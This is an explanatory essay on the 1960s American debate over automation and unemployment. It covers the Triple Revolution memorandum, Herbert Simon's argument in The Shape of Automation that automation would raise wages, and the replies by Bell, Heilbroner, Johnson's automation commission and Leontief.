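# Herbert Simon's "The Shape of Automation" and the 1960s Debate over Cybernation and Jobs

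## The alarm over cybernation and the 1964 Triple Revolution memorandum

In the early 1960s, American economists, social critics and politicians argued over whether computers would put many people permanently out of work. In March 1964, a group of writers, activists and scholars sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. *The Triple Revolution* argued that machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and that everyone should therefore receive an income as a right. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, argued in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that automation would raise wages and leave people employed, although he expected machines to match human abilities soon.

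Automation here means using machines to do work that people did before. Cybernation, a word that has since dropped out of use, meant production run by computers linked to self-regulating machines. The debate was over technological unemployment, which is lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing workers.

### Unemployment and its two explanations

Official unemployment in the United States averaged a little over 4% in 1957, jumped in the recession of 1958 and was still above its 1957 level when the memorandum appeared. Another recession ran from April 1960 to February 1961. In *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2014), the economist Timothy Taylor reports that the rate rose from 5.0% in June 1959 to 7.1% in May 1961 and did not fall back to about 5.0% until August 1964. During that slow recovery, many people blamed machines for unemployment.

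The machines were new and fairly few. ENIAC, the first electronic computer, went into service in 1946, weighed 30 tons and could store twenty ten-digit numbers. *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), published in The American Interest, says the country had only about 16,000 computers by the mid-1960s, but Ben Seligman, a union research director who signed the memorandum, wrote in Commentary in 1964 that there were already 20,000 in 1963. Industrial robots were even newer. George Devol had invented the Unimate, a hydraulic arm with a memory, by 1954, and it was first used in 1961, according to Portside.

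Economists had two standard explanations for the joblessness. One was weak aggregate demand, meaning too little total spending on goods and services. When spending falls short of what the economy can produce, firms in every trade leave workers idle, and the remedy is a tax cut, cheaper credit or more public spending. The other was structural unemployment, which persists because workers' skills or locations do not fit the available jobs. A laid-off coal miner in West Virginia gains little from a general boom if the openings are for typists in Chicago, so on this view the government has to retrain people or help them move.

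Congress heard both views in early 1961. Time's *Two Kinds of Unemployment* (1961) reported that William McChesney Martin, chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the problem largely structural and warned that a massive stimulus would bring inflation, while Walter Heller's Council of Economic Advisers blamed "inadequate demand". President Kennedy called both men in, and they agreed that both kinds of unemployment existed and that each needed its own remedy. The government then tried both remedies. Congress passed a retraining law in 1962, and in October 1963 Heller told a Senate committee that a huge tax cut would by itself bring unemployment down to 4%, as Charles Killingsworth (1979) recalled in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*.

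Congress had hoped to retrain 400,000 workers within three years, but Seligman counted only 27,500 who finished a course in 1963, of whom 17,000 used their training. People who worried about cybernation thought neither remedy could be enough, however well funded.

### Michael's forecast and Theobald's income guarantee

The social scientist Donald Michael coined the word "cybernation" in *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest* (1962), a report for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research center in Santa Barbara, California. He introduced it in a footnote to avoid repeating "automation and computers", and took it from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's name for the study of communication and control in people and machines.

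Michael collected cases in which output had grown much faster than staff. The Census Bureau needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and only fifty in 1960. The Bell telephone system carried 50% more calls than ten years earlier with only 10% more employees. Some of his examples are weaker than they look. The fall he quoted in car-industry employment, from 746,000 in 1955 to 614,000 in November 1960, compares a boom year with a month of recession.

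Michael was more original in challenging the usual answers to fears of job losses. He argued that services, which optimists expected to absorb displaced factory workers, were automating too, and he pointed to self-service shops, automatic elevators and a vending machine at Macy's that sold 36 different items and gave change. Repair work, he argued, would not grow much if a technician could simply replace a faulty component. Retraining assumed there would be a job afterward, and he said nobody had seriously proposed what displaced service workers should retrain for.

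He also thought the damage would be hard to see. Firms that cybernated would mostly stop hiring rather than fire people, so the effects would come late, in scattered places, and mixed up with those of recessions and foreign competition. By the time anyone could trace them to the machines, the equipment would already be running. This account of displacement is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a believer can always attribute a lack of visible job losses to delay.

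Michael expected that within twenty years machines would do "a credible job of original thinking", as good as that of most middle-level employees, and would take over most of the routine factory and office tasks they could do. Many of the remaining people would work short hours on public tasks that the government had deliberately kept from the machines. He still rejected a moratorium because research and foreign trade depended on the technology. He also saw two ways his forecast could be wrong. There might be at least as many tasks worth doing as people available to do them, in which case public works could revive private hiring, though he thought only continuous central planning could sustain this. Or mass unemployment might cut consumers' buying power so far that firms could no longer afford to cybernate.

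Robert Theobald, an economist, went beyond the forecast to propose a guaranteed income, paid to everyone as a right, whether or not they work. He made the case in May 1963 in an essay that filled an issue of a magazine and became the book *Free Men and Free Markets*. The Nation's *Abundance and the Basic Income Guarantee* (2013) summarizes his argument that the problem of the age was abundance rather than scarcity, and that technology would free so much labor and capital that the gains would go to the rich unless the government changed how it distributed income. He predicted rising unemployment among unskilled, older and young workers, and wrote that "no conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result." This claim put him at odds with both standard camps, especially the demand camp.

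In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, an essay of August 1964, Theobald (1964) used Michael's word "cybernation" in a narrower sense. He used "automation" for a fixed line of machines that turned a block of metal into an engine block. It was fast but inflexible, which limited the number of people it could replace. In cybernation, a computer controlled such machinery and could switch it from task to task. He cited estimates that conventional work might one day need only 10%, or even 2%, of the labor force. He wanted a guaranteed income written into the Constitution, with no agency or court able to suspend it, because he believed people would not be free if officials could withhold it.

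### The memorandum and its argument

According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, Theobald wrote the memorandum with W. H. Ferry, a vice-president of the body that ran the Santa Barbara center, and Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*. Twenty-six people signed the covering letter of March 22, 1964, and the text printed by the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) has nine more names at the end. The full list included the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling, Michael Harrington, whose book *The Other America* dealt with poverty, the student activists Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin, and Bayard Rustin, who had organized the March on Washington. Donald Michael did not sign. Economists were a minority of those who did. Gunnar Myrdal signed but noted that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so", and Robert Heilbroner, who would take up the subject again in 1966, was among the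 nine additional names.

The three revolutions were cybernation, nuclear weapons that had made war futile, and the worldwide demand for human rights. The committee devoted most of the memorandum to cybernation.

"The Triple Revolution" argued that computers joined to self-regulating machines formed "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor." But Americans received their share of that output mainly through wages from their jobs. A worker replaced by a machine fell back on relief or unemployment insurance and became what the committee called a "minimum consumer". The goods that this person needed but could no longer buy went unproduced, so other workers lost their jobs and spent less too. The economy could therefore have idle factories, idle workers and unmet needs all at once. The committee believed that military and space spending, at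 10% of national output, was keeping the situation from getting worse, but the government had begun to trim it.

Most economists would have answered that people still wanted many things, such as schools, parks and clean water, and that the government could raise spending until everyone who wanted a job had one. The committee accepted that these wants existed but denied that an economy that distributes purchasing power through jobs had any adequate way to turn them into sales. This denial is the weakest part of its argument, because a government can give people money without first finding them work, as a guaranteed income does. The committee complained that Congress had blocked or delayed many earlier proposals, and that the measures it passed, such as retraining and aid to depressed areas, were disconnected and not designed for a transition to a different kind of economy. Neither complaint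 shows that a large enough rise in total spending would fail to create jobs.

### The figures

Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, grew by an average of more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, and the committee took this as the mark of a new era. Seligman compared growth of about 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 with 3% from 1947 to 1960 and 3.6% after that. He also showed how this growth affected jobs. Hours of work grow at roughly the rate of output growth minus the rate of productivity growth. With 60 million people in the private labor force and productivity rising by 3.6% a year, an economy whose output stood still would lose about 2.1 million jobs a year. Young people entering the labor force needed another 1.5 million, so output had to grow by around 6% a year to keep unemployment from rising.

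The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to productivity growth from any source, not just computers. Three years is also a short period on which to base a claim of revolution, especially during a recovery, when firms put idle plant back to use and output per hour tends to rise quickly. The sociologist Daniel Bell criticized the claim of acceleration in The New York Review of Books in 1965.

The committee noted that the official unemployment rate had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the sixties. The government counted about 4 million people as unemployed, but the committee thought it "reasonable to estimate" that over 8 million wanted work and had none, since the official count left out those who had given up looking. It gave no calculation for this total. It separately cited the nearly 4% of the labor force in 1962 who wanted full-time work but could find only part-time jobs. When the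 official rate fell to 5.1% in 1964, Theobald attributed the fall mainly to discouraged people leaving the labor force.

The committee said that private industry had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". The figure appears to come from a table in the government's 1964 Manpower Report, which Seligman described, though he gave the period as 1957 to 1963. Federal, state and local governments had hired 46% of the additional workers and nonprofit institutions 16%. Government purchasing accounted for 19%, part-time jobs from private demand for 14%, and full-time jobs from industry's own efforts for 5%, or roughly 215,000. So the committee's figure leaves out part-time jobs and every job that a government order had paid for. Including them brings the total to over 1.6 million. That is still a poor result for private business,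 but it is far from the committee's claim that private job creation had "almost entirely ceased except in services".

The memorandum also cited evidence less directly related to machines. Some 38 million Americans lived in poverty, and the poorest fifth of the population received 4.7% of total income in 1963, compared with 4.9% in 1944. Nearly all of this stagnation came before 1960, when the committee itself dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation.

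### Jobs and civil rights

The committee linked cybernation to the civil rights movement, which had marched on Washington in 1963 for jobs as well as freedom. It argued that Black workers were the hardest hit of the groups cybernation was driving out of the economy, and that they were trying to enter "a tradition of work-and-income" that was vanishing even for white workers. It called promising them jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax". Michael had similarly observed in 1962 that machines were moving into the docks, factories and mines where Black men had found their steadiest work.

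Unemployment was about 30% among Black teenagers, against 15% among teenagers generally. The committee also reported that Black unemployment was regularly more than double the white rate "whatever their occupation, educational level, age or sex". A gap that persists between people with the same occupation and schooling is hard to blame on machines, and it points at least as much to discrimination by employers.

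### Remedies and the first replies

The committee was alarmed by cybernation but wanted more of it. It called for the "encouragement and planned expansion" of the new methods and rejected proposals to slow technological change to give industry time to adapt. It argued that the wealth machines produced could free people for teaching, learning and other activities that the market neglected. Its central demand was "an adequate income as a matter of right" for every individual and family, to replace the existing patchwork of relief and unemployment insurance. The committee named no amount and did not estimate the cost.

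For the years of transition it proposed a longer and more conventional program:

- federal training for an additional 100,000 teachers a year
- at least $2 billion a year of public works, with 150,000 to 200,000 jobs expected from each billion
- 700,000 to 1,000,000 units of low-cost housing a year
- rapid transit, and public power stations that would burn coal from distressed areas
- heavier taxes on excess profits, and unions that would organize the unemployed

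"The Triple Revolution" proposed that democratic planning bodies at every level of government gather data on cybernation, encourage it and smooth its effects. It also proposed that the government use its licensing power to regulate the speed and direction of change, which is in tension with the committee's refusal to slow change down. The public works it proposed were small relative to the unemployment it described. By the committee's own ratio, $2 billion of public works would create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, while it believed 8 million people lacked one.

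Two signers, Theobald and the Detroit auto worker and author James Boggs, dissented from this part of the text in a footnote. They held that machines would also fill the new conventional jobs, while people turned to new forms of "work" and "leisure". They therefore thought public works and housing programs suited the old economy of scarcity and would do little to move the country into abundance. Their objection is more consistent with the memorandum's premise than the program is, because machines that can do nearly everything with little human help can also build dams and houses.

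The White House answered on April 6 in a courteous letter from Lee C. White, an assistant special counsel to the president. He listed what Johnson had already done: the war on poverty, a committee on the economic effects of defense cuts, and a request to Congress for a commission on technological change. He promised the memorandum's ideas "thoughtful consideration" and did not mention the guaranteed income. Johnson later signed the law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress.

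Parts of the press were ruder. In *Own the Machine* (1964), Life's editors wrote of "the Ad Hoc boys" and their "abrupt leap into socialism". They did not expect the proposal to matter in that year's election, but thought worries about cybernation might foreshadow the voting issues of 1972 or 1984.

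## Simon's argument that automation would raise wages, 1960 to 1965

Herbert Simon expected even more of computers than Donald Michael did, yet he thought people would keep their jobs and earn more. He called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative, as Daniel Bell noted in The New York Review of Books in November 1965.

### Simon and his book

Simon taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. The biographical entry *Herbert A. Simon* lists a 1975 Turing Award, the main prize in computing, and a 1978 Nobel Prize in economics. In a talk published by the National Academies Press, he dated the start of research on artificial intelligence to 1955, when he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw began work on the Logic Theorist. The program looked for proofs of theorems using heuristics, or rules of thumb that shorten a search.

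In a 1957 speech written with Newell, Simon said that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected that within a "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind can. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) puts that period at about ten years.

Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) is a 111-page book on the long-term economic effects of automation, the prospects for automating offices and factories, and the use of computers in management decisions. Much of the material was not new. Simon had published an earlier edition in 1960 as *The New Science of Management Decision*, a volume of the Ford Distinguished Lectures, and he reused that title for a 1977 revision. The 1965 book also draws on "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay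 he wrote in 1960 for the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school.

Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in an online list of AI predictions, takes the sentence from the 1965 book and so gives the deadline as 1985. *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to *The New Science of Management Decision*. If the sentence was already in that book's 1960 edition, the deadline was 1980.

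The 1960 essay makes a similar forecast. Simon wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" it would be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations." But he added that this "says nothing of how we shall use them." A firm that could replace an employee with a machine would still have to ask whether the machine was worth more elsewhere. Simon's case for continued employment depends on this distinction between what machines can do and what it pays to have them do.

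Simon's argument predated the *Triple Revolution* memorandum. He had published a mathematical paper on the effects of technological change in 1951, and by 1960 he was applying the principle of comparative advantage to computers. After *The Shape of Automation* came out, he attacked the Triple Revolution by name in "The Automation Bogy," published in *Dissent*. He listed Michael, Robert Heilbroner and Ben Seligman among the "criers of alarm" who preached it, and complained that they were diverting liberals from more important problems.

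### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the principle that each producer should do the work at which it is relatively, not absolutely, better. Economists usually credit it to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth century and mostly apply it to trade between countries, but Simon applied it to people and machines. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* paraphrases page 6 of his 1965 book as saying that people and machines will each go into the processes in which they are relatively more productive, so both can be fully employed however unequal they are.

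Suppose that in an hour a machine can type 100 letters or make 10 repairs, while a person can type 2 letters or make 1 repair. The machine is better at both jobs, but it could type 10 letters in the time it takes to make a repair, while the person could type only 2. If the person spends an hour taking over one repair from the machine instead of typing, the machine can type 10 more letters and the person types 2 fewer. Together they make the same number of repairs and type 8 more letters.

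How they divide the gain depends on how many letters the owner gives for a repair. The person will not accept fewer than 2, because an hour of typing would produce that many. The owner will not give more than 10, because the machine could make the repair in the time it takes to type 10. An hour of the person's work therefore trades for between 2 and 10 letters. The person has a job and is better off than without the machine, even though the machine could do that job ten times as fast.

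Simon expected that if computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, the number of bookkeepers per thousand employees would fall and the number of stenographers would rise. Bell quoted the sentence from the 1965 book, and the economist Richard Langlois quoted it from the 1960 essay in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002). Simon applied the same idea to executives. If computers made equally good decisions but were a hundred times faster on investments and only ten times faster on employees' grievances, firms would give the investments to the computers and leave the grievances to the executives.

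Whether a firm automates a job depends on prices as well as speeds. Suppose an hour of computer time costs 300 times as much as an hour of an employee's time. The firm would save money by using a computer for bookkeeping if each hour of computer time replaced 1,000 hours of work, but lose money by using it for dictation if each hour replaced only 100. If computer time cost only 50 times as much as an employee's time, the firm would computerize both jobs. Stenographers would then have to accept half their former pay to compete with the computer, unless another employer had better-paid work for them.

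Comparative advantage leaves people with work to do, but it doesn't guarantee them any minimum wage level. A worker who can find a job only at a wage too low to live on is hardly better off than the jobless "minimum consumer" of the memorandum. To show that automation would make workers richer, Simon needed a separate argument about wages.

### The work left for people

First, though, he had to say where people's relative advantage lay. Machines had already taken over the supply of power, he wrote in the 1960 essay, along with many simple, repetitive tasks that join eye, brain and hand. He thought people kept their greatest comparative advantage in three things:

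- using the brain as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver
- using the senses and hands flexibly
- using the legs, on rough ground as well as smooth, to bring those abilities wherever they are needed

Simon expected machines to match the human brain long before they matched human eyes, hands and legs. He wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not duplicate the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities "within the next decade".

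Simon also saw that engineers could often avoid the harder problem of building a machine that adapts to a complicated environment by simplifying the environment to suit the machine. Langlois illustrates the two approaches with the crossing of the American continent. Explorers walked and climbed over whatever they met, while the railroad companies laid tracks that removed nearly all the variation in the ground, so that a fast but inflexible locomotive could make the trip. Factories similarly simplify the environment for their machines. On this view, people keep the work that is too varied to standardize, or that a firm does too rarely for standardizing to pay.

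Simon used this to predict what work people would do in 1985. Some would still do small-scale tasks that required coordination of hand, eye and brain. Others would maintain the machines, especially by preventing breakdowns. Managers would spend less time supervising and more on non-routine problems, and other people would design products, processes and organizations. Many would work in personal services, where they had to deal with other people, and Simon wrote that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen."

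As Langlois reads the essay, Simon expected people to move gradually from assembly and routine maintenance into design, management and personal service. This does not fit well with his forecast that computers would soon match the brain while hands and legs remained hard to replace. In that case, people's relative advantage should have shifted away from design and toward repair, cleaning and other physical work. Simon could reply that computers might still be relatively better at some kinds of thinking than at others, as in his example of the executive. But he would then need to know those relative advantages for machines that nobody had yet built.

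### The wage equation

In the first chapter of his 1965 book, Simon argued that automation would raise wages. The economist Joshua Gans worked through the argument on his blog, Digitopoly, after noticing that it contained the central result of a much later paper on robots and wages.

Simon imagined an economy with only one good, which people can consume or save. What they save becomes capital. Grain is a convenient example, since people can eat it or keep it for seed. Labor is the only input in fixed supply, and firms can choose among techniques that combine labor and capital in different proportions. Competition drives the cost of producing a unit of the good down to its price, which Simon set at 1:

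w·a + (1 + r)·b = 1

Here w is the real wage, the amount of the good that an hour of work buys. The labor coefficient, a, is the number of hours needed to produce one unit of the good. The capital coefficient, b, is the amount of the good that a firm must put in as capital to produce one unit. The interest rate is r. A firm repays capital with interest, so if it borrows one unit of grain for seed, it must return 1 + r units.

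Suppose someone invents a technique with different coefficients, a′ and b′. Firms will adopt it only if it is cheaper at the current wage and interest rate, that is, if w·a′ + (1 + r)·b′ is less than 1. The first firms to use it make a profit, so they expand and others copy them, and they all need workers. Since the model has no reserve of extra labor, they bid up the wage until the profit is gone and a unit again costs 1. If r has not changed, only a rise in w can bring the cost back to 1.

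Rearranging the equation gives the wage directly:

w = [1 − (1 + r)·b] / a

If a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and the interest rate is 5%, capital costs 1.05 × 0.4 = 0.42 per unit of output. That leaves 0.58 to pay for half an hour of labor, a wage of 1.16 an hour. The table compares this starting point with three possible inventions, the third at two interest rates.

| Technique | a | b | r | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
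| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5% | 1.16 |
| Less labor, same capital | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5% | 1.45 |
| Same labor, less capital | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5% | 1.37 |
| Less labor, more capital | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5% | 1.19 |
| Less labor, more capital | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% | 1.125 |

In the second row, the invention only reduces the labor needed for each unit, which is just what people feared from automation, yet the hourly wage rises by a quarter. Workers get the whole gain because labor is the scarce input. Savers supply capital at the going interest rate and cannot claim more.

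In Simon's model, an invention that saves only capital also raises the wage. A reader of Digitopoly tried other numbers and found that the wage fell, but he had lowered the price of the good without lowering the cost of a unit of capital. In Simon's economy the two are the same good, so they become cheaper together. In a real economy, machines and consumer goods have separate prices, so the effect on wages depends partly on whether machines become cheaper relative to the things workers buy.

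### The interest rate

Simon thought progress could lower wages in only one way, shown in the last two rows of the table. A new technique would have to use more capital per unit of output but save more on labor than the extra capital cost. If enough firms adopted it, they would compete for capital, "creating a scarcity of capital and pushing interest rates sharply upward."

With the original technique, an hour of work yields 2 units, of which 0.8 replaces the capital used up. Of the remaining 1.20, the worker receives 1.16 and savers 0.04. With the technique that needs more capital, an hour yields 2.5 units, and 1.25 remain after replacement. At 5% interest, the worker gets about 1.19 and savers about 0.06. At 10%, savers get 0.125 and the worker 1.125, which is less than the original 1.16 even though the economy has become more productive. The wage falls below its old level once the interest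 rate passes about 7.2%.

In this example, the two techniques cost the same at an interest rate of about 11.1%. Above that rate, firms would return to the old technique because it needs less capital. The invention therefore cannot by itself keep the rate above that level, so the wage cannot fall below about 1.11. This is a loss of about 4%, which would hurt workers but leave them far from destitute.

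Simon expected the interest rate to hold steady because he thought it depended on how willing people were to put off consumption. If capital was short and firms offered more than the usual return, people would save more, and the added capital would bring the return back down. If firms offered less, people would save less until the return recovered.

However, saving takes time, and wages could be lower while the capital accumulates. Simon also assumes that people will keep adding to their savings without requiring a permanently higher return. Economists later developed the objection that people may require one, which would keep the interest rate high. Even if wages rise, the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, can fall. In the example above, it falls from about 97% to 95% with the interest rate unchanged at 5%.

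The equation describes the average worker in an economy where everyone has a job. A bookkeeper whose skill has lost its value may earn less for years while the average rises. The model also excludes the memorandum's spiral of lost jobs and lost spending, because Simon assumed that people either consume what they produce or turn it into capital, so total spending never falls short. He did not prove that spending could not fall short in the United States of 1965.

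Simon dealt with unemployment separately. In a May 1966 letter to the same magazine, he wrote that "economic institutions, not technology," determined the level of employment. Bell had explained this more fully in discussing the book. Automation means fewer workers for each unit of output, he argued, but total employment also depends on demand, and could hold steady if spending grew as fast as productivity. Simon's position was therefore close to that of the economists who blamed weak aggregate demand for the joblessness of the early sixties, and his optimism about jobs relied on governments keeping demand high enough.

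### Why workers were not like horses

Simon opened the chapter with horses, which had done much of the country's work until engines replaced them. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. The economist Wassily Leontief later used the same comparison in a well-known warning about human workers.

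Simon thought the comparison between workers and horses failed because the number of horses depends on the market for them. Owners breed horses when the work or the sale price will cover the cost of raising them. When tractors and trucks reduced the demand, owners bred fewer, and the supply soon shrank to match. In his model, a horse is a kind of capital. People don't decide whether to have children based on how many workers employers want, so the number of workers does not fall just because firms want fewer of them. The wage has to change instead, and in Simon's equation it rises.

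Simon's argument explains why the workforce would not shrink as the horse population did, but it does not show that workers will always earn enough to live on. When a horse's work was no longer worth its feed, the owner could sell it or not replace it. A person whose work is worth less than food and rent still needs both, and Robert Theobald wanted a guaranteed income for that situation.

In the model, every technique needs some labor, which protects workers because firms that want to expand must compete for them. Horses lost this kind of protection when engines took over nearly all their work, since a farmer with a tractor had no reason to bid for a horse. If machines could do any work a man can do, as Simon forecast, some firm might find a technique with a labor coefficient of zero. That firm would pay no wages and could expand without hiring anyone.

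## The dispute of 1965 and 1966 and how the predictions turned out

### Bell's rebuttal

Daniel Bell answered the memorandum in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He agreed that unemployment was a serious problem but denied that automation had caused it.

He began by asking where the automated factories were. Charles Silberman of *Fortune* had found no fully automated process in any major American industry, ten years after computers came into use. The Labor Department had studied 36 large industries and thought computers might control production in 14 of them. Eight of those, including oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanized.

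Bell then turned to productivity, the only consistent measure of technological change he could find. It had grown about 50% faster since the war than in the decades before. But the fastest growth, 5.7% a year, was in farming, and Bell attributed this to surplus workers leaving for better-paid factory jobs. When a farm has more workers than it needs, some can leave without reducing the harvest, so output per remaining worker rises even without new machines. In manufacturing, where cybernation should have shown up first, productivity had grown by only 2.5% a year.

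Bell gave no prewar manufacturing figure for comparison, and his long averages could have hidden a very recent jump of the kind Ben Seligman saw in the early 1960s. But the averages do show that the memorandum's new era was not yet visible in the postwar record as a whole.

He himself attributed joblessness to slow growth in demand. Because productivity and the labor force were both rising, he reported, national output had to grow by 4.5% a year to keep unemployment from increasing, and it had grown that fast in only three of the previous eight years. He blamed the Eisenhower administration's deflationary policies. One economist had asked skeptics whether anyone believed that unemployment would persist through another war like Korea.

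Bell cited lectures by the MIT economist Robert Solow against the structural explanation. If machines were making unskilled workers unemployable, unemployment should have become more concentrated in certain regions and occupations. Solow found that regional differences in unemployment had not widened between 1950 and 1960, and that its distribution among occupations and industries had not shifted either.

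Bell was less persuasive about the federal government, a heavy user of computers. A survey of 1,325,000 employees in ten agencies found that computers had displaced only 1,628 people in three years, and that no more than 2% of those had lost their jobs. But Donald Michael had predicted that employers would mostly stop hiring rather than fire people, and a survey of existing employees cannot measure that. Bell conceded that such organizations would create fewer new jobs than they would have without automation, but he thought this harmless as long as they kept growing.

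### Heilbroner, Simon and Theobald

The economist Robert Heilbroner accepted much of this account of the present but did not share its optimism about the future. In March 1966 he reviewed Simon's and Theobald's books together and, as Akst (2013) recounts in *Automation Anxiety*, doubted that demand could grow forever. Simon expected average family income to reach $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after the turn of the century. Heilbroner projected the same growth to $56,000 in 2025, $112,000 in 2045 and $224,000 a century ahead. He thought people would stop wanting more goods and services long before then, unless the economy was to become "a collective vomitorium." This limit on demand would also limit how many workers firms hired.

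Simon replied in The New York Review of Books in May. He agreed that machines had displaced workers from farms and factories, but pointed out that those workers had stayed in the labor market. After half a century of technological advance at nearly the current pace, unemployment was below 4% and falling. He declined to worry about incomes in 2046 and asked whether Heilbroner would have trouble spending $14,000 a year, the average Simon expected for 1986, or $28,000 in 2006. He predicted that the economic problems of his own generation and the next would be "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance."

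This was a good answer about the ceiling, but Heilbroner had a second argument that did not depend on one. He restated it in The New York Review of Books, in the same issue as Simon's letter. He argued that displaced workers had gone into services because richer customers wanted more services and because service work had been slow to mechanize. He expected the second reason to disappear. If machines could displace service workers as effectively as they had displaced farmhands, those workers would need other work. He said nobody could rule out in advance that they would find still other services to perform, but he guessed that society would instead have to create public jobs, shorten working hours or have people retire earlier. A ceiling on demand would make this happen sooner, but he did not expect one for 50 to 75 years.

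Simon and Heilbroner disagreed about whether the past was a guide. Simon had the better evidence, since workers had found new jobs through every earlier wave of machinery. Heilbroner argued that they had always moved into work machines could not yet do, so their success was weak evidence about a time when no such work remained. Simon's reply in principle was comparative advantage, but in his letter he only referred Heilbroner to the book for the argument.

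Robert Theobald attacked Heilbroner from the other side. Theobald (1966) recalled that Heilbroner had mocked the guaranteed income in 1963, then signed the memorandum that demanded it, and now accepted it for the long run, which was "still a long way off." Theobald thought Heilbroner "straddles two views" by trying to prepare for a new economy and wait for it at the same time. Theobald predicted that a child then in Head Start, the new federal preschool program, would go to college in a society startlingly different from 1966.

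Heilbroner answered that he and Simon had disagreed only about timing. He favored immediate income guarantees for the poor, but thought a general guarantee would badly damage the market system while the country still depended on it. He could consistently expect a problem in 2030 and oppose the remedy in 1966, but his opposition is harder to reconcile with his having signed a memorandum that called for giving everyone an income as a right, without delay.

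### The automation commission

Johnson's National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress issued its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966, between the publication of Bell's essay and Heilbroner's review. The commission rejected the view that a glut of productivity was about to make paid work obsolete, but it also rejected complacency. Its agreement with Bell is not independent support for him, because he was one of its fourteen members, along with Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the IBM chairman Thomas Watson.

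The commission compared productivity growth before and after the war, which Bell's essay had not done. Including farming, productivity had grown by 2% a year before the war and 3.2% after it. Excluding farming, the figures were 2% and 2.5%, so more than half of the apparent acceleration came from agriculture. But a study of twenty major inventions found that the average time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. The commission concluded that change had sped up somewhat, without a sharp break.

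The commission distinguished two questions about unemployment more explicitly than Bell and Simon had. Technology helps determine who loses their job, but total demand determines how many people are out of work and for how long. "The basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work," the commission wrote. Output grew by 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 but by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960. An extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year in the second period would have prevented the rise in unemployment.

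The commission pictured job seekers in a line, with the most attractive to employers at the front. Education moves a person forward, but how far down the line employers hire depends on demand. If so, a general boom should help the least educated most, whereas on the structural view it should not help them. In 1965, the unemployment rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among high school graduates, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. One year of boom is a short test, but the result fits the demand camp's prediction.

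The commission thought some people would need help even in a boom. It warned that nonwhite workers' unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate if they kept only their existing share of each occupation. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs. It also recommended fourteen years of free public education, a national computerized system for matching people with jobs, and permanent help for families who had to move for work.

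The commission's most radical proposal was a floor under family income. Under the existing welfare rules, a family that earned an extra dollar lost a dollar of benefits. The commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which would withdraw only part of the benefit. If the government guaranteed a family $3,000 and took back 50 cents for each dollar earned, a family that earned $2,000 would still receive $2,000 in benefits. Its total income would be $4,000, which is $1,000 more than if it had earned nothing. Cost estimates ran from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year, depending on the design.

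This resembles Theobald's guaranteed income, but the commission's reasoning was different. It was thinking of people who could not work or earned too little, and said that its concern was "economic progress, not fear of technological change." In 2014, Timothy Taylor of Conversable Economist thought that the commission's description of the problem still sounded modern but that its remedies now sounded fairly extreme.

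### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief reviewed the commission's work in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He liked its remedies but thought its diagnosis had missed the point, and he raised two objections.

One problem was inflation. The commission relied on the government to raise spending whenever it fell short, but unions might respond by demanding higher wages and firms by raising prices, so the stimulus would create fewer jobs. Since 1962 the government had asked them to keep wage and price increases within voluntary limits. Many recent contracts had given raises far above the 3.2% that the president recommended, and the commission had not said what to do about it.

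Leontief's other objection was a fable about horses. About twenty million horses worked in the United States in 1910. They had been eating better each year and working shorter hours. Farm animals worked 1,846 hours a year in 1890 and 1,638 in 1920. Leontief imagined a national horse commission in 1907, when cars were few and tractors had not yet appeared. It would have projected the long growth in horse employment forward and worked out how much demand had to rise to keep every horse busy. When tractors came, it would have recommended tax cuts and public spending. Official figures would have shown output per horse soaring, because farms were producing more with fewer horses, and "no amount of deficit spending could have delayed a sad ending."

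Extra spending creates jobs only if firms meet the new orders by hiring. Once a tractor can do the work for less than the cost of a horse's feed, a farmer who gets more orders for grain buys more fuel or another tractor, rather than another horse. The same would be true of any person whose work a machine could do for less than that person needs to live on.

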